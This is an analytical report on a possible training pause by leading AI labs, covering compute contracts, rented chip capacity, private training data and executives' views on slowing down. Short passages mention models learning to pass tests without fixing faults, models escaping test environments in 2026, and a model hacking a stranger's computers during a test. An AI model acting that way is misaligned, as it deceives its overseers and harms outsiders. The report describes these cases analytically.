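The Amazon, Google and Microsoft contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes the minimum even if it uses less. Spread evenly over the term, the Amazon minimum is about $11 billion a year. If the two companies settled up annually and Anthropic used only $4 billion of capacity in a year, Anthropic would owe Amazon the other $7 billion.

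SpaceX's terms with Anthropic have changed several times. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. By October the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month, starting when SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. The earliest dates for giving notice on the two agreements had also moved, to January and March 2027. The earliest they could end is therefore between the beginning of April and the end of June 2027, depending on the exact days.

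Anthropic will therefore pay the full $120.5 billion only if neither side leaves the deal early. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter account for only $14.1 billion in contracted sales in the company's own accounts.

At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, compared with an average of $11 billion to Amazon and less than $7 billion to Microsoft. The SpaceX contract is the easiest of the three to end.

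### Why the published totals differ

Press estimates of Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to about $807 billion, mainly because they count different contracts. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story from September, used a confidential draft of the prospectus and covered six partners. The amounts in the story add up as follows, in billions of dollars:

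111.1 (Google) + 110 (Amazon) + 31.4 (Microsoft) + 161.2 (Broadcom) + 84.5 (SpaceX) + 20 (AMD) ≈ 518

The first four make up 80% of the total, which matches Anthropic's statement that about 80% was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

Tom's Hardware got $782 billion to $807 billion by adding up every deal in the October prospectus that had a stated amount. Most of the difference comes from $125 billion to $150 billion of further TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 and the Nscale and Lambda contracts. The rest comes from larger deals with SpaceX, Microsoft and Google. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* gives a total of $542 billion to $567 billion, which it attributes to *Fortune*. That total adds the same future TPU capacity to $417 billion of other agreements.

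These are all press calculations, and they mix minimums, maximums and estimates. Anthropic published its own total in November, at first $895.4 billion and then $900.9 billion in the filing of 10 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That total covers purchases and leases running as late as 2045.

For a pause of a year or two, Anthropic's near-term bill is more useful than any of these totals. The company expects to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. At the end of September 2026 it had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, enough to pay at that rate for about two years with no revenue. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to run out of money soon and have to give chips back to its suppliers.

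Some of the later capacity may never be built. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that $213.8 billion of the commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, or come with termination rights. Nearly all of that money is due after September 2027. If a lab had stopped training, lenders might refuse to finance new data centres for it, and then the followers would not get those chips either.

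### OpenAI's suppliers

OpenAI has postponed its share sale until next year and has not published a comparable prospectus, so much less is known about how its contracts end. The amounts below come from company announcements and press reports.

| Supplier | Reported commitment |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Another $250 billion of Azure services, contracted in October 2025 |
| Oracle | $300 billion |
| Amazon | An increase of $100 billion in early 2026 |
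| CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company | About $22.4 billion by September 2025 |

The Oracle and Amazon figures appear in The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*, which also reports that OpenAI expected to spend about $45 billion on servers in 2026, most of it with Microsoft. Stargate, a $500 billion plan for new data centres, overlaps with some of these contracts, so adding its cost to the table would count some capacity twice. OpenAI expects to share that cost with Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the UAE fund MGX.

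Microsoft and Amazon are the only OpenAI suppliers among the four companies that might take the lead. If OpenAI paused and gave up capacity at Oracle or CoreWeave, Meta or xAI could try to rent it, but they would have to compete with other customers for it. Microsoft matters most because it would also have a licence to the models OpenAI had been training. Microsoft and OpenAI have not said what OpenAI would owe if it used less than the $250 billion of Azure services it agreed to buy.

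### How much compute a training pause would free

Anthropic moves its compute between research and serving customers as needed and doesn't publish the split. Tom's Hardware estimated the split from the accounts for the first half of 2026, when Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute.

| Use | Cost | Share of compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude | Up to $0.64 billion | Up to 7% |
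| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | At least 66% |

A training pause would probably free less than two thirds of Anthropic's chips, because the last row also includes safety research and Anthropic staff's own work with Claude, both of which could continue during a pause.

The split has probably also changed since June. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter was $9.86 billion, including $5.0 billion for short-term capacity. SpaceX received about $5 billion that quarter from its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Neither company has confirmed that these are the same payments, but most of the short-term capacity probably came from SpaceX. If Anthropic used all the short-term capacity to serve customers and divided the rest as before, research and training would account for about a third of its compute spending that quarter.

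A pause would therefore probably free between a third and two thirds of Anthropic's compute, measured by cost, minus whatever it kept for safety research and internal work. Even in the low case, the share of chips freed could be higher than a third, because Anthropic pays much more for short-term capacity than for similar capacity under long contracts.

Much of the freed compute would go to customers. Anthropic told investors that it has consistently had more demand than it could serve. If it had given customers all its research compute in the first half of 2026, it could have served about three and a half times as much demand as it did. Its revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, and at that pace demand would take about ten months to fill the extra capacity. It would take longer if demand grew more slowly or if Anthropic needed less compute for each request, and both are likely.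 So Anthropic could have more chips than it needed for much of a two-year pause.

### Which contracts it would end first

Anthropic would have good reason to keep the chips it has to pay for anyway and give up those it can stop paying for. It trains mostly on long-term capacity. Amazon is its main training provider, and Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes Rainier, an Amazon campus dedicated to training and running Claude. If Anthropic stopped training there, it could move customers' requests from SpaceX's data centres to Rainier and then stop using SpaceX's. Anthropic already has software that spreads work across Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips.

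So a pause in training on Amazon's chips could free SpaceX's. Cape Fear Advisors also assumes Anthropic would drop SpaceX first, though for a reason unrelated to a pause. Anthropic has said it plans to replace expensive short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as that arrives.

Amazon could still offer to reduce what Anthropic owes in return for some of the chips, and both companies might prefer that to leaving the chips idle. Amazon's engineers already know how to use Trainium, so the chips would be worth more to Amazon than to Meta or xAI. Getting them back would save Amazon time and money but would not fix its shortage of senior researchers.

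TPUs that Anthropic gave up would be even less useful to the four companies. About half the value of the deals on Tom's Hardware's list is for these chips. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, Andrew Giudici of the credit rating agency KBRA considers them harder to rent out again than Nvidia chips because fewer customers can use them. Meta, xAI and Microsoft rely much more on Nvidia chips. If Google paused too, much of this capacity would return to Google while it was not training either.

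### Colossus 1 as an example

Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and about 300 megawatts of power, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic turns to Elon Musk-owned SpaceX for AI compute*. Anthropic uses the site mostly to serve customers and could go on using it if it stopped training today, so a pause would not directly free any chips there.

Even if Anthropic had moved the customers to Rainier, it would still owe rent on Colossus 1. The May agreement set the rent at $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. At that price per chip, Colossus 1 alone would cost about $850 million a month. The companies have since amended the agreement, so the price may have changed. Anthropic could not leave the agreement before April, and perhaps not before the end of June, so leaving Colossus 1 idle until then would cost $3 billion to $6 billion.

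Anthropic could recover some of that by subletting, if SpaceX allowed it. The May price works out at about $5.30 per chip-hour. In late November SpaceX was reportedly offering some of its older chips for about $5, so Anthropic might nearly break even. But rental prices would probably fall if several labs stopped training at once, and SpaceX has little reason to let a tenant compete with it for customers.

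Anthropic would most likely serve customers there until the contract allowed it to leave, then give notice. SpaceX could also end the contract to get the chips back for Grok. Musk said in May that SpaceX had asked for the short contract term and that he wanted to be able to reclaim capacity if xAI needed it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*.

SpaceX was less definite when it described its plans to the US securities regulator in June. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", or that SpaceX could use it for its own models.

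SpaceX has already faced this choice on a small scale. *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (Sen) cites a SemiAnalysis report that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips. These are probably the H200s in Colossus 1, which has the same number. SpaceX is reportedly looking for a new tenant for them, with delivery in early 2027. It does not seem to want them for Grok, because the site's mixture of chips and ageing network caused problems. At $5 per chip per hour, a new tenant would pay about $180 million a month.

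xAI would gain only modestly from taking back all of Colossus 1. The site's 200,000 older chips, running at 40% of their theoretical speed, would need about 72 days to repeat the computation used to train Grok 4, compared with 26 days for a single training building at Colossus 2.

### The part of Colossus 2 that SpaceX rents out

The capacity that SpaceX rents out at Colossus 2 could matter more. The May agreement covers 325,000 chips, and Colossus 1 has 220,000, which leaves about 105,000 at Colossus 2. SpaceX has cut its price for small Blackwell clusters to between $10 and $12 per chip-hour, which Sen reports is closer to what large customers pay. Anthropic's monthly payment is due to rise by another $1.85 billion, which would rent about 250,000 more chips at $10 per chip-hour.

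Google also rents chips from SpaceX, for about $920 million a month. At the same price of $10 per chip per hour, that would pay for about 126,000 chips. If all this added capacity is at Colossus 2, Anthropic and Google together rent roughly 480,000 chips there. That would be about 40% of the 1.21 million Musk planned to have by the end of December, and more if the two companies pay less than $10. This estimate is rough because SpaceX has not published how many chips each customer gets, but it suggests that xAI has far fewer chips available to train Grok than the total at Colossus 2.

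By the same estimate, if Anthropic and Google both paused and gave up everything they rent from SpaceX, xAI could use about 80% more computing power than it could with Colossus 2's remaining chips alone. No other known contracts would give one of the four companies so much computing power so quickly. Most of the chips xAI gained would be modern and in large clusters, unlike those at Colossus 1.

SpaceX would give up a lot of rent if it used the chips for Grok. At the full rates, Anthropic and Google would pay it about $12 billion a quarter, while its entire revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $14.6 billion. It would be under great pressure to find new tenants, possibly including Meta, which already rents several gigawatts. If enough labs stopped training, however, new tenants would pay much less, and SpaceX would give up much less rent by using the chips for Grok. A joint pause would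 therefore help xAI more than if Anthropic alone stopped renting.

Anthropic may not leave at all. On 18 November Musk said Anthropic had told him it would most likely want another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* notes that this is about 4.5 times the total capacity SpaceX expected to have by the end of October. Neither company has announced an order, and Musk had an interest in talking up demand for his data centres.

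The other evidence is mixed. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that, according to an unconfirmed note from a meeting between Anthropic and analysts, the SpaceX contract would not continue beyond mid-2027. Musk and the note could both be partly right if Anthropic plans to give up its older chips and wants newer ones instead.

Musk also said that in Anthropic's worst case, severe limits on AI would leave it unable to use the capacity. A government-enforced pause could be such a limit, and would make the short notice period very valuable to Anthropic. The more Anthropic relies on SpaceX for its growth on these terms, the more compute a pause could return to xAI.

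### Whether an owner could cut off a lab

If a leading lab had not paused, an owner might also try to slow it down by refusing or limiting its access to chips. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that other companies could limit its compute or raise the price. Anthropic depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computers, and all three are developing competing models.

SpaceX has the clearest power to do this. Musk said in November that he would end the contracts if he thought Anthropic was doing something "really terrible for the world" (Asianet Newsable, *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO*). From early 2027 he could end them without a reason. If SpaceX supplied most of the $5 billion of short-term capacity, it accounted for about half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter. Losing that capacity with 90 days' warning would force Anthropic to choose between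 serving customers and doing research. But SpaceX would also lose its largest customer, which provided 34.5% of its revenue that quarter.

Amazon and Microsoft probably cannot end their contracts so easily, because these are mostly non-cancellable. But they could quietly deliver new capacity late or give their own models priority. Microsoft has already told investors that some of the chips it rents from others are arriving later than planned, though there is no evidence that it caused the delays on purpose. Anthropic can cancel any part of its order that Microsoft fails to deliver, but it would still need to find the chips somewhere else.

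Both companies would also lose money if Anthropic did badly. Sales of Claude through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue between January and June 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The cloud companies keep a fee from each sale. Amazon also has a stake of roughly 9%, worth close to $100 billion at the price of Anthropic's November share sale, by a rough calculation. If Amazon cut off Anthropic to help its own models, which still trail Claude, it would risk Anthropic's rent, the sales fees and the value of its stake.

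Amazon cannot use its shares to control Anthropic's decisions. Its stake cannot exceed 12%, and its shares carry no votes. Amazon also has no seat or observer on the board. Google, which has invested about $23 billion, also holds non-voting shares. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a special share, and a trust elects most of the board.

The suppliers gain more influence by lending to Anthropic. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion in financing, which it releases as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom accepts notes at 9% interest in place of some rent, but the rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. A pause that reduced Anthropic's growth could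 therefore raise the cost of its chips when it needed them less. These terms give Anthropic a financial reason to keep a pause short, though none would prevent one.

Microsoft is in a similar position with OpenAI, since it owns about 27% of the company and rents computers to it. Microsoft could perhaps slow OpenAI down by holding back new capacity, but OpenAI also buys from Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave. If OpenAI chose to pause, Microsoft would have less to lose from competing with it, because Microsoft could still collect rent on the computers OpenAI used to serve existing customers.

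## What private data and large user bases add

Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon also have records of what huge numbers of people write, buy, program and ask for, which are much harder to rent than chips. This data can make a model more capable. Distribution, an existing route to customers, is a separate advantage that brings users and revenue. The revenue can pay for more training, but neither improves the model by itself. Meta, for example, could put even a mediocre model in front of more than three billion people within days.

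### What each company may train on

The table gives the main records each company holds and what its own terms allow.

| Company | Main records | What it may use to train general models |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Posts, private messages, chats with its AI assistant | Adults' public posts and chats with the assistant, but not private messages unless someone shares them with the assistant |
| xAI | Posts on X, coding sessions in Cursor | Public posts, unless the user opts out, and sessions of Cursor users who have privacy mode switched off |
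| Microsoft | Code on GitHub, coding sessions in GitHub Copilot, office files and email | Public code and the sessions of individual Copilot users who haven't opted out, but not business customers' files or prompts |
| Amazon | Alexa requests, shopping records, cloud customers' data | Alexa requests, product reviews and shopping records, but not what customers send to models through Bedrock |

The law narrows some of these permissions. In the European Union, a company needs a legal basis to train on personal data. Meta postponed training on Europeans' posts in 2024 after the Irish regulator objected. It began the training in May 2025, after a German court refused to block it, and gave users a right to object. X agreed in a 2024 Irish court case to stop training Grok on some European posts. The United States has no general federal privacy law, but companies must follow narrower laws and keep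 their own promises. Amazon paid $25 million in 2023 to settle a case about how long it kept children's Alexa recordings.

The data a company can use freely is often available to its rivals too. Microsoft owns GitHub, for example, but any developer can copy the public code there. The most valuable records are those such as businesses' years of spreadsheets, contracts and email, and Microsoft has promised not to use most of them. Breaking that promise would endanger a cloud and office business that earns far more than its models do. Office therefore helps Microsoft's AI work mainly as a way to sell models. Posts on Facebook and X are easier to use, but most are short and, like requests for Alexa to set a timer, contain little about how to carry out a long task.

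### Turning recorded work into training tasks

Ordinary text usually records what someone concluded but not how they got there. A coding session records the request, the files the programmer opened, the failed attempts, the corrections and the version the programmer kept. A model can learn to imitate these sessions by predicting each next step, as it would predict the next word in text. It then tends to be about as good as the people or models it copies.

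A developer can also turn the record into a reinforcement learning environment. Suppose a programmer fixed a fault in a piece of software. The developer restores the code as it was before the fix, writes an instruction describing the fault and gives the model tools to read and edit files. Tests that failed before the fix and passed afterwards provide the score. The model then tries the task many times. In one common method, training strengthens or weakens each attempt according to

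A = r − r̄,

where r is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails, and r̄ is the average over all attempts at that task. If two of eight attempts pass, r̄ is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, A is zero every time and the model learns nothing from the task.

Tasks become less useful for training as the model improves, so developers need a steady supply of harder ones. But the model can find a better solution than the one a programmer recorded, because it is scored on its result, not on similarity to that solution. It also doesn't need a stronger model to copy. Training environments could therefore still help a company that started behind, even after it had caught up with leading labs that had stopped.

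The score has to be right, though, because a model may learn to pass the tests without fixing the fault. Good tests are much easier to write for software than for a legal memo or a presentation, so coding sessions are easier to convert than office documents. Developers without private data can also make a start. SWE-bench, a benchmark built in 2023, takes its tasks from faults and fixes that were public on GitHub.

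### Meta's conscripted engineers

Meta has assigned thousands of staff to this kind of work. In March 2026 it invited volunteers to join a new unit, Applied AI Engineering, and in April it made the transfers compulsory, according to The Standard's *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026). The unit builds tools and tests for agents that write code and carry out complex tasks. Thubron's *Meta is reassigning 7,000 workers to AI jobs while laying off thousands* reports that in May Meta moved 7,000 people to four new AI organisations, including Applied AI Engineering, while laying off about 8,000.

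SemiAnalysis' figure of about 3,000 engineers covers only those building environments. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) put the whole unit at 6,500 people in June. The two numbers are compatible if the rest were labelling data or building tools, but Meta doesn't seem to have published a breakdown.

Meta also records its own employees' computer use to train agents. Its Model Capability Initiative software logs mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work applications and takes occasional screenshots. Thubron reports that staff cannot opt out and that more than 1,000 backed a petition against the software. Meta can collect records of real office work this way without accessing customers' files. American law gives employers wide freedom to monitor work computers, much more than European law does.

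According to LatestLY's *Meta Layoffs*, Zuckerberg said in a leaked recording that using Meta's workforce to train models would be "a very big advantage if we can do it", but he called the idea a "hypothesis". SemiAnalysis was more confident and, in 卜's summary, expected the effort to produce private data that commercial suppliers could not match. Suppliers may be unable to match it, but Microsoft and Amazon also employ many thousands of engineers. If each of the 3,000 engineers on Meta's effort cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $1.5 billion, about 1% of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. Another large company could copy the effort if its engineers would tolerate it.

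Stan describes open revolt among Meta engineers who had to label data, and reports that even the company's technology chief called the reorganisation "atrocious". In *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, Orosz (2026) accused Meta's leaders of wrecking an engineering culture that had worked for two decades. Resentful engineers may write tasks carelessly, and good engineers may leave. Meta's models did improve at agent work over the following months, but by October they were also built on larger base models, so outsiders have no good way to tell how much the environments contributed.

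### What Cursor's data did for Grok

xAI acquired its most useful private data by buying a company. SpaceX and Cursor became partners in April 2026, under an agreement that let SpaceX either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion fee, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. SpaceX chose in June to buy it and completed the purchase on 14 August.

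By then the two companies had already trained Grok 4.5 together. Its training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, according to NeuronFeed's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 to challenge enterprise coding market*. Cursor promises not to train on the code of anyone in privacy mode, so it could not legitimately use all of its customers' sessions. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) notes that Cursor appealed to developers partly because of its arrangements not to retain their data. The training data therefore probably came more from individuals than from large companies with strict rules.

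Musk has said that xAI added the Cursor data late in Grok 4.5's training and would include it from the start in the next model. He called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him. That was close to the truth on the Artificial Analysis index, where it scored two points below Claude Opus 4.8. handyai, in *Model Drop*, gives its results on more specific tests:

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
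|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA, office automation | 51.4% | 48.5% | 48.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 64.7% | 69.2% | 80.4% |
| DeepSWE 1.1, software engineering | 53% | Not given | 70% |

Grok 4.5 led in office automation but trailed Fable 5 by about 16 points on both software tests. If coding sessions were the main reason for its improvement, one would expect it to do best at software engineering. Its 16-point gain over the previous Grok on the main index is also hard to credit to Cursor's data alone, because xAI had switched to a much larger base model. The data may still have helped a lot, since Grok had been especially weak at coding.

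According to handyai, Cursor left scores from its own benchmark, CursorBench, out of the launch after disclosing that Grok 4.5's training data had accidentally included a copy of Cursor's code. A company that trains a model on its private data can easily contaminate the private tests it needs to evaluate that model.

Grok 4.6 came out only a month later, so it probably reused much of Grok 4.5's training. Grok 4.7 had a larger base and trained for longer on tasks lasting several hours, according to Cursor. It was probably the first model that could have been trained on the Cursor data from the start. But its disappointing scores are a poor test of the data because xAI apparently made a mistake with the penalty for long answers. Data cleaning evidently remained necessary even after trillions of tokens had been collected. For Grok 4.8, IBTimes UK reports that engineers spent considerable time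 cleaning the examples that teach the model to follow instructions.

The $60 billion also bought distribution. Semafor's *Musk acts fast, but can it last?* argues that Musk realised late that he needed a platform like OpenAI's Codex to make his model useful as an agent. SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build on 30 November 2026, and programmers who use it can now switch to Grok without changing tools.

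### OpenAI's threat to withdraw

Recorded sessions of programmers working with Claude or GPT also contain those models' answers, which the leading labs' terms forbid customers from using to train competing models. This limits how much of the Cursor data xAI can properly use, and OpenAI did not trust xAI to respect the limit.

On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says that Musk's companies had broken contracts before, and cites his admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that the admission was about distillation.

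The immediate loss would have been small, because OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Losing Claude, which handled a large share, would have hurt much more, but Anthropic instead promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. OpenAI extended its deadline on the day it expired, then dropped its plan to cut Cursor off. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that an agreement announced on 2 December will make OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, available in Grok Build, with stronger protections on how SpaceX can use their outputs.

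Neither company has explained how the protections work. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its share sale. If so, OpenAI valued Cursor's distribution enough to accept some risk of distillation.

If the top labs paused, their existing models would probably stay in Grok Build, but those models' answers would stop improving. xAI would still see which answers programmers kept and which they corrected, and it could learn from this data without copying a competitor's model.

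### Whether data and users decide who leads

Llama 4 is strong evidence that private data and a large audience are not enough to produce a leading model. Meta's published description of its training data lists public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with Meta AI, but the models were still well behind the leading ones. Microsoft has owned GitHub since 2018 and Amazon has sold Alexa since 2014, and neither has used these to build a leading model. The data may have helped these companies, but it clearly didn't make up for what they lacked.

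Anthropic reached the frontier without a social network or an office suite. 卜 reports SemiAnalysis figures showing that its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $60 billion by July 2026, with 75% to 85% coming from customers who pay by usage. By then Claude Code was producing more than 7% of all code submissions on GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

Private data still matters, because Claude Code gives Anthropic the kind of task records that xAI bought Cursor to get. Since 2025 Anthropic has trained on coding sessions and chats from consumers who allow it, though not on those of business customers by default. But Anthropic had to build a model that programmers wanted before it could collect many such sessions. Its success suggests that a good model brings in useful data at least as much as the other way around.

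A very large audience can also use up compute. SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI spent about $0.70 a month on each of more than 900 million free users, or at least $7.6 billion a year. If Meta served three billion people at the same cost, it would spend about $25 billion a year. Advertising might cover that, but the chips used to serve those people would not be available for training.

A pause would not necessarily give the followers a lead in data, because OpenAI and Anthropic could keep serving customers and their agents would keep working on new tasks. Where customers' terms allowed it, the labs could save records of this work and train on them when the pause ended.

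## Whether the four companies would slow down too

Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon could take the lead only if they kept training while the leading labs paused. In September 2026, after Amodei proposed pacing frontier AI development, Zuckerberg rejected a joint slowdown, Musk and Nadella welcomed a slower pace, and Amazon avoided taking a side. There is no public sign so far that any of the four has slowed its training as a result.

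### Zuckerberg's case for letting each lab decide

In a post on X on 15 September, Zuckerberg argued that every lab has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to train its models at a safe pace. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes him as saying that a company whose AI causes harm faces "significant liability". He also argued that users won't want an agent that ignores their instructions. Later that month he told NBC News, "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination," according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). He accepted, however, that a lab should take whatever time it needs when it finds a problem.

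Zuckerberg's example was Meta's decision to hold Muse back for several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to do the same. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) describes Muse as a model, but ABC News identifies the delayed product as the Muse agent. Meta kept releasing new Muse Spark models in the meantime, so it had delayed a product without pausing training.

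Zuckerberg's argument works best for harms that customers notice. Meta may lose a user if its agent books the wrong flight, but if a model breaks into a stranger's computers during a test, the victim isn't a customer and may never find out who did it. Liability gives companies some reason to prevent such harms, but no company can pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst outcomes. A lab that slows down alone also bears the whole commercial cost, while everyone shares the benefit.

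He also wrote that Meta had committed "the significant majority of compute" to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. That commitment covers only a share of Meta's compute, and the total is growing very fast. If Meta deployed the 7 gigawatts it planned for 2026 and kept 70% for serving people, the remaining 2.1 gigawatts would be more than twice Epoch AI's September estimate for Colossus 2. It is also unclear whether a new Muse model would count as serving people or as racing towards recursive self-improvement, since a better coding agent serves customers and also helps Meta's researchers build the next model.

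### Musk's endorsement and his promise to accelerate

Musk reposted Amodei's essay on 12 September with the comment "Dario is right". Two weeks later, in the post where he predicted that SpaceX would take first place, he promised to keep accelerating, according to TecnoAndroid's Italian translation.

A person can, without contradiction, want everyone to slow down and still race until everyone agrees to. Musk has done this before. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI earlier that month, and it released the first Grok that November. This time, too, xAI kept adding chips to Colossus 2 and was still training Grok 4.8 in November. His endorsement is some evidence that he would accept a rule binding everyone, but very little evidence of what he would do if the three leading labs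 stopped voluntarily and left first place open to him.

### What Nadella and Suleyman have supported

Microsoft's Satya Nadella wrote on 13 September that an AI is "not worth pursuing" unless it helps humanity and is under human control (Raj, 2026, *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing*). He welcomed embedded evaluators and also the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right as the design goal" (The Free Press Journal, *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*). NDTV's *Not Worth Pursuing If* interprets this as a wish for enough time to get safety mechanisms right, not as a call to halt.

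That seems correct, and Nadella's conditions narrow his support further. He wrote that a handful of entities must not control the development of superintelligence, and that countries, companies and academia should all have a say. He also wanted to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI". Microsoft could cite either point as a reason to keep training if three labs agreed among themselves to pause. Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators employee-like access, but Nadella made no equivalent promise for Microsoft in his post.

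Suleyman had set out his own limits before the September debate. He wants what he calls humanist superintelligence, which Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* describes as subordinate and controllable. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system that could run away from it. But in June 2026 he said he wanted to "keep developers building at the absolute frontier", according to TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first*. These statements are consistent if Microsoft expects to keep its models controllable as they improve. If Microsoft acted on them, it would stop when its own model looked dangerous, which might be long after the leading labs had stopped.

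### Amazon's late and cautious answer

Amazon said nothing until late on 16 September, when a spokesperson answered a question from Reuters. The spokesperson said labs should release models when they are ready and safe, but "we don't see it as a choice between progress and safety". According to The Straits Times' *Amazon enters AI safety fray, calls for "rigorous testing," safeguards*, Amazon warned of risks if this didn't happen collectively and expected the industry and government to work out protections together. Amazon didn't call for a slowdown or say whether it would adopt the measures other companies had announced.

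Jassy has since shown little enthusiasm for the idea. In a podcast interview published on 23 October, he called cybersecurity a more urgent threat than the more outlandish scenarios in which AI destroys humanity, according to Huxiu's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026). Models can now find many software flaws that people missed, so he thinks companies need agents that can repair and redeploy their code within minutes. That is a reason to build better AI systems for defense, and probably to build them quickly.

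Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, gave the fullest statement in a 1,300-word blog post on 23 November. He argued that AI systems should be built like cars, in which the emergency brake is a last resort after the ordinary brakes and steering, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'*. He wants engineers to keep a system's outcomes under control whatever model it runs. For instance, an agent should have no more permissions than the person using it, and often far fewer. Moore (2026), in *Get the foundation right*, reports that Garman also urged companies to be bold in deploying AI.

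Tight permissions are sensible for an agent that sorts invoices, but they are less reassuring for a frontier model in training, because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened when models got out of test environments meant to contain them. Garman may accept that engineering sometimes isn't enough. Hindustan Times paraphrases him as saying that responsible development might include halting production of new models, even while others release theirs without proper testing. If the paraphrase is accurate, he has gone further towards a unilateral pause than his colleagues. But eight days later Amazon launched Ergo, and it plans to train larger models next.

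### What the companies have promised in writing

All four companies have made promises that could, in principle, require them to stop a training run. In May 2024 they and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. The commitments are not legally binding, and each company sets its own thresholds.

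The frameworks that followed in 2025 differ mainly in whether they cover training as well as release. Meta said it would stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, such as one with biological weapons, if it couldn't reduce the risk. Microsoft said it would pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently mitigate. Amazon tests its Nova models against "Critical Capability Thresholds" and promises safeguards before it deploys any model that reaches one, so it could keep training while it worked on them. xAI's framework also focused on release. One of its conditions was that a model should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure.

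A rule that requires a company to stop when its own model reaches a dangerous level does little to make the four companies stop together. A follower's model will normally reach that level later than a leader's did, so OpenAI could have good reason to pause months before Meta's framework required Meta to act. A company can also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause.

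Outside evaluators have wider support. Zuckerberg called them "industry best practice" and said that Meta's lab already used them in several areas. Microsoft (2023) promised that before it released any highly capable new model it had trained itself, independent experts would test the model, including for dangerous capabilities. Amodei's version is more demanding because it would give evaluators employee-like access, so they could see a problem during training. None of the four companies seems to have promised such access or given an evaluator the power to stop a training run.

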